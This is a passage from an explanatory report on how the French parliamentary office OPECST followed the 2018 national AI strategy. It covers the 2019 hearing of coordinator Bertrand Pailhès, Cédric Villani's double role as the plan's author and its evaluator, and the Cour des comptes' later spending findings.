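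He was more afraid of what people would do with AI. He mentioned business practices that increase inequality and deliberate manipulation through targeted messages. The news at the time was widely covering Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had used Facebook data to try to influence voters. He also thought humans might end up taking orders from technology, through thoughtlessness or because they had turned it against one another, even if no machine became conscious and decided to destroy them.

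He made this judgement in April 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. The fears he put first were well founded, but he supported his forecast of "for a long time" only by appealing to what experts believed. He also overstated their agreement, since Nick Bostrom of Oxford, whom de Ganay and Gillot had met, took the danger seriously.

Writing in Opinions Libres within days of the report's publication, Ezratty complained of a related gap. He said the report did not mention research into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. He called this research the elephant in the room and thought it raised important ethical questions. DeepMind was already working on it, and its head, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the conference where Macron presented the strategy.

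## How did OPECST follow the strategy, and could Villani judge his own plan?

OPECST followed the 2018 strategy rather loosely. It discussed Villani's report a week after Macron's announcement and questioned the official in charge eighteen months later, but it does not seem to have set up the regular monitoring that one of its members had asked for. Villani played a central role in both meetings.

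### A request for monitoring

At the joint meeting with the economic affairs committee on 5 April 2018, Claude de Ganay, co-author of the 2017 report, asked whether the Office could create a parliamentary mission to follow the strategy. He said that he and Gillot had always wanted continuity. He was thinking especially of the money, since the government had announced large sums, according to the minutes in OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani, député, premier vice-président* (2018).

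Villani said he completely agreed, but he then described a less definite plan. He thought the Office would have to look at AI in one field after another, because covering transport, industry and the rest in full would have stretched his report from 250 pages to 500 or even 1,000. He added that evaluating research policy was part of the Office's job, so it would certainly come back to the new research institutes. Longuet, who closed the meeting, suggested a series of meetings on the subjects of the report's annexes, with energy added. He worried most about health, fearing that a country that failed to organise its own data would lose out to private providers that had organised theirs.

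Neither of them named a rapporteur or set a date for a first review, and no formal mission seems to have followed. Nobody mentioned one at the hearing of September 2019. When Stéphane Piednoir, by then president of the Office, reviewed its AI work in November 2024, he went from the 2017 report to Villani's government mission and then straight to the study his colleagues had just finished, according to OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). The Office did study some fields separately, more or less as Longuet had suggested, and in 2019 it published a report on AI and health data and a short note on facial recognition. But Parliament could not learn from studies of single fields whether the government was keeping to the whole plan.

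The public sent in more questions online than the April meeting had time for, so the Office later published written answers to 26 of them, *Réponse de Cédric Villani, premier vice-président de l’OPECST, à 26 questions d’internautes* (Villani, 2018). One person thought €1.5 billion was too little. Villani replied that it was a very good start for the areas most exposed to foreign competition, and that what mattered was what came next. Another person asked how the state could publish the source code of systems that learn from data. He replied that publishing code gives an illusion of transparency if the code is too big or complex to understand, and that being able to test the system matters more.

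Someone also asked whether the question platform was hosted in France. The company that ran it answered that it used Amazon's cloud service, on servers in France. This was a little awkward, because Villani had told the meeting that sovereignty was one of the three key words of his report.

### The hearing of September 2019

On 26 September 2019 the Office heard Bertrand Pailhès, the national coordinator, whose post Villani's report had recommended. According to the minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, Pailhès tracked the strategy in a colour-coded spreadsheet of just over sixty lines, which he updated regularly. In each of the main ministries involved, a team of five to ten people carried out the actions. Pailhès helped start the actions, checked that they did not contradict one another, and looked after subjects that belonged to no ministry, such as ethics.

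Pailhès distinguished two levels of evaluation. The first is whether the government has launched an action, which the spreadsheet covered. The second is whether the action has had any effect, for example whether France has become a better place to do AI research. He was still building indicators for the second level with Inria, and he wanted to rely partly on the European Commission's indicators. He could not yet say whether France ranked fifth or eighth in the world for AI research.

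Research was the most advanced part of the strategy. An international jury had chosen four 3IA institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, with 120 to 130 research chairs between them, and the government planned about forty more chairs elsewhere. Each chair was worth between €250,000 and €1 million. Pailhès admitted that the best-known researchers in the field could get €5 million to €20 million in the United States or Canada.

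Villani asked whether the status of Saclay, a research centre south of Paris with an international reputation in AI, could change after it had failed to win an institute. Pailhès did not expect a second round soon. Villani had a local interest in the answer, since his seat was in Essonne, where Saclay is, but the question was fair. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, reported in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the jury had looked more at the projects than at the institutions' underlying strengths, and that this may have led it to pass over major universities such as Paris-Saclay.

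The Health Data Hub, a national platform for giving researchers and companies access to health data, was also making progress. Pailhès said it had secured about €80 million and would get its legal form within weeks. The government had already chosen six pilot projects in April. One of them, from the company Vidal, aimed to improve the warnings doctors see when two drugs may interact. It could use past cases in the national health insurance database to adjust the warnings to the real risk.

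Pailhès also assured the Office that the platform's hosting would be under public control. The platform opened early, in April 2020, because of the Covid-19 crisis, and its data went onto Microsoft's cloud. The hosting later became contentious, and the Office would have needed a second hearing to test the assurance.

Other parts of the strategy had hardly begun. Villani pointed out that Pailhès had covered only three of the four priority sectors, leaving out the environment. Pailhès replied that the ministry had a data strategy but had not yet presented it, and that officials were still working out how to use AI for environmental monitoring and how to limit AI's own energy use. Plans for retraining workers were at the same stage, with a detailed study under way in the Hauts-de-France region. Pailhès was interested in Elements of AI, a Finnish online course for the general public, though Villani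 had written the year before that he was sceptical of online courses as a way to train people in large numbers. Pailhès said the government had no major instrument for spreading AI through ordinary companies.

Villani asked whether anyone had used the rule that let public researchers spend half their time with a private company, and whether it had slowed the departure of researchers to the big foreign laboratories. Pailhès had no estimate, but his impression was that the losses were less severe than in March 2018.

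### The students nobody could count

The target for student numbers is the clearest example of how hard the strategy was to check. Villani reminded the hearing that in his report he had wanted to triple or quadruple the number of students in AI and related subjects, and that the government had decided to double it. He asked what would happen in practice.

Pailhès had neither a starting figure nor a later one to show whether the number of AI students had doubled. He said officials were still deciding how to count them, which was difficult partly because French universities run their own affairs. He did have a count of master's programmes in AI, which had almost doubled, from about eighteen in 2015 to thirty-five in 2018. That count doesn't show how many students were enrolled, and most of the increase happened before the strategy could have had any effect.

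Doctorates were easier to track because the state funded them through a specific call. The aim was to double them from 250 to 500 a year. But they involved only a few hundred people, while companies mostly needed engineers and technicians.

Students were interested in AI. Pailhès had heard that every final-year student at ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, now chose to specialise in data or AI, and that courses on energy or water were becoming hard to fill as a result. The difficulty lay with the state. Villani said he had seen early on that the government had no effective way to make universities expand their courses.

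The spending seems to confirm this, since the Cour des comptes found that the government committed none of the €128 million it had planned for higher education below doctoral level. The 3IA institutes taught more than 13,000 people a year by Inria's estimate, but this was not their priority and the figure is not a count of students. The government had therefore cut Villani's target, then failed to fund the smaller one, and could not measure the result.

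### Villani's verdict, and who heard it

Villani ended the hearing by saying that everything was moving forward, but at unequal speeds. His first main criticism was that the coordinator kept good track of amounts, actions and institutions, but not of how many specialists France had or would have. The second was that Pailhès measured progress against the French plan and not enough against other countries. Villani mentioned the Chinese AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee, who was travelling the world saying that the United States and China were about to win the race and that China would later win it alone. Even at a decent pace, France would be in a worrying position if its competitors advanced much faster. Villani said the Office would watch the institutes and the Health Data Hub, especially how fast they got going.

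Only six of the Office's 36 members were there to hear it: the deputies de Ganay and Villani, and the senators Bernard Jomier, Longuet, Piednoir and Catherine Procaccia. Thirteen others sent apologies. Ten members had come to the meeting in April 2018, when the strategy was new and in the news.

The two deputies had each worked on an AI report, de Ganay for the Office and Villani for the government. De Ganay thanked Villani for the whole initiative and asked how the jury had chosen the chairs. Piednoir asked the most sceptical question, which was how the state could persuade people to hand over their data when many French households distrusted even the new electricity meters. Procaccia recalled that some members had found the 2017 study too theoretical and futuristic when de Ganay and Gillot took it on, but she now thought it was just the kind of forward thinking the Office was meant to do.

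### Could he be a fair judge?

By then Villani was connected to the plan in several ways. As a deputy, he had worked on amendments to the personal data bill in early 2018. He didn't want the law to reserve the notion of "public interest" for public bodies, since private companies can also do work of public interest, especially in health. At the 2019 hearing he said he had also fought in the Assembly over the legal status of the Health Data Hub. He wanted a quick and flexible arrangement, with clear rules on who contributed data, who paid to use it and who regulated it. He remarked that "opening" health data means little until someone has defined the terms.

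Villani's two roles were public. When an Assembly mission on the bioethics laws heard him in November 2018, its minutes introduced him as both vice-president of OPECST and the author of a report on AI (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Cédric Villani* (2018)). The minutes of a May 2019 hearing on shared medical records did the same (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, sur le dossier médical partagé* (2019)).

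There is a good case for letting him do both. He knew the subject and the plan better than anyone else in the Office, and his questions showed it. A member who had only read the coordinator's slides might not have noticed that the environment was missing, or remembered that the student target had once been higher. He had also stayed in regular contact with some of the people running the strategy. Most of his questions were about promises the government had not kept, so he was not protecting it.

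Longuet had defended the arrangement in April 2018. He said the Prime Minister's request showed that the executive and the legislature can each use what the other knows when relations between them are balanced, and he thanked the voters of Essonne for having the good idea of electing Villani. This is a reasonable defence of the mission, but Longuet was speaking before any scrutiny of the strategy had begun, and being the right person to write a plan does not necessarily make a deputy the right person to evaluate it.

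The case against Villani judging his own plan is that the Office exists to inform Parliament, yet he, one of its two leaders, had worked for the executive and then questioned the official carrying out his proposals. His mission had ended in March 2018, so he no longer answered to the Prime Minister, but his reputation was still at stake in the plan. Even his written answers of 2018 mixed the two roles, because he used the Office's headed paper and his title there to defend his report to the government.

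The September 2019 minutes are inconsistent about who chaired the meeting. The cover names Villani and the first page names Longuet, but Piednoir opened the meeting. In practice, Villani introduced the subject, asked by far the most questions and closed the discussion.

This probably affected what the Office asked. Villani was very well placed to ask whether the government was carrying out the strategy, but badly placed to ask whether it was the right one, which Parliament might also want to know. He pressed Pailhès on targets and delays, and on whether the rule about researchers' time was working, but he did not ask whether the four priority sectors had been a good choice. When he remarked that finance needed less of a push from the state than the other sectors did, Pailhès answered that he had understood the report that way and put it into practice accordingly, and nobody else took the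 point up.

Nobody objected to the double role at either hearing. The earlier attempts to abolish temporary missions had not addressed what a deputy should do after completing one.

On balance, it was useful for Villani to take part, but the Office should not have let him lead. It could easily have named two other members as rapporteurs, as it does for its studies, and heard Villani as a witness. Other parliamentarians did ask for an assessment. In minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of a mission on digital sovereignty asks the ANR, which funds much of French research, to take stock of the strategy and the four institutes.

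### What later evaluations found

The fullest evaluation came from the Cour des comptes. It published a first report, on the research part, in April 2023, after the first phase of the strategy had ended, and a wider one in November 2025. The wider report compares what the government planned to spend between 2018 and 2022 with what it committed:

| Area | Planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | €445 million | €588 million |
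| Defence and security | €410 million | €366 million |
| Public services and data | €154 million | €204 million |
| Economy | €390 million | €114 million |
| Higher education, except doctorates | €128 million | €0 |
| Total | €1,527 million | €1,272 million |

These figures are approximate and differ from those Pailhès gave the Office, which included about €700 million for research. The Cour des comptes reported that the administrations had great difficulty reconstructing their own spending, because the money came from many existing funds and nobody had tracked all of it closely. De Ganay had asked the Office in April 2018 to monitor this spending.

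The monitoring also got worse after the hearing. Pailhès's time as coordinator ended two months later, in November 2019, and the post moved to the economy ministry in March 2020, with little more than a deputy to help. Although Villani had asked for more figures, the administration gradually stopped tracking its indicators and adopted a new shared set only in 2024. This suggests that a single hearing had little power to change how the government worked, even when the person asking had written the plan.

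The auditors thought the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind. They credited the strategy with the four institutes, which brought together more than 500 researchers, and with Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that most researchers could use free of charge. But the institutes only really got started in 2021, and just 8% of their chairs were international. Some of the people involved blamed unattractive salaries for the difficulty in recruiting from abroad. Villani's team had wanted to solve this problem by doubling starting pay.

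About a third of the 2018 report's recommendations were still largely undone in 2025. The auditors based this partly on information from the national coordinator, so their judgement is not fully independent, though a coordinator would have little reason to exaggerate the failures. They also noted that the government launched the second phase of the strategy, announced in late 2021, without evaluating the first. Villani was president of the Office then, and an evaluation by two of his colleagues would have been well timed.

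The Office looked back on the strategy with some pride but little analysis. In March 2024 it heard Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, co-chairs of a new government commission on AI. Piednoir introduced them by saying that France owed the first version of its AI strategy to a former president of the Office (OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024)). Bouverot said the commission had consulted Villani and called his 2018 report excellent, but added that France now had to go faster and spend more. By her account, the policies that followed his report had come to about €3 billion over eight years. The commission wanted €5 billion a year for five years.

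The Office's own study of November 2024 was less exposed to the problem of 2019. The governing boards of both chambers requested it, and the Office appointed four rapporteurs, two from each chamber and all with different political leanings, none of whom had written the 2018 strategy. According to the Sénat's official summary, the study compares the national strategy with those of other countries, as Villani had asked Pailhès to do five years earlier.

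By April 2026 the 2024 report had become the Office's reference point. Opening a hearing that month, Piednoir said the report had predicted some of the changes under way, but that others were arriving faster than members had imagined (OPECST's *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA »* (2026)).
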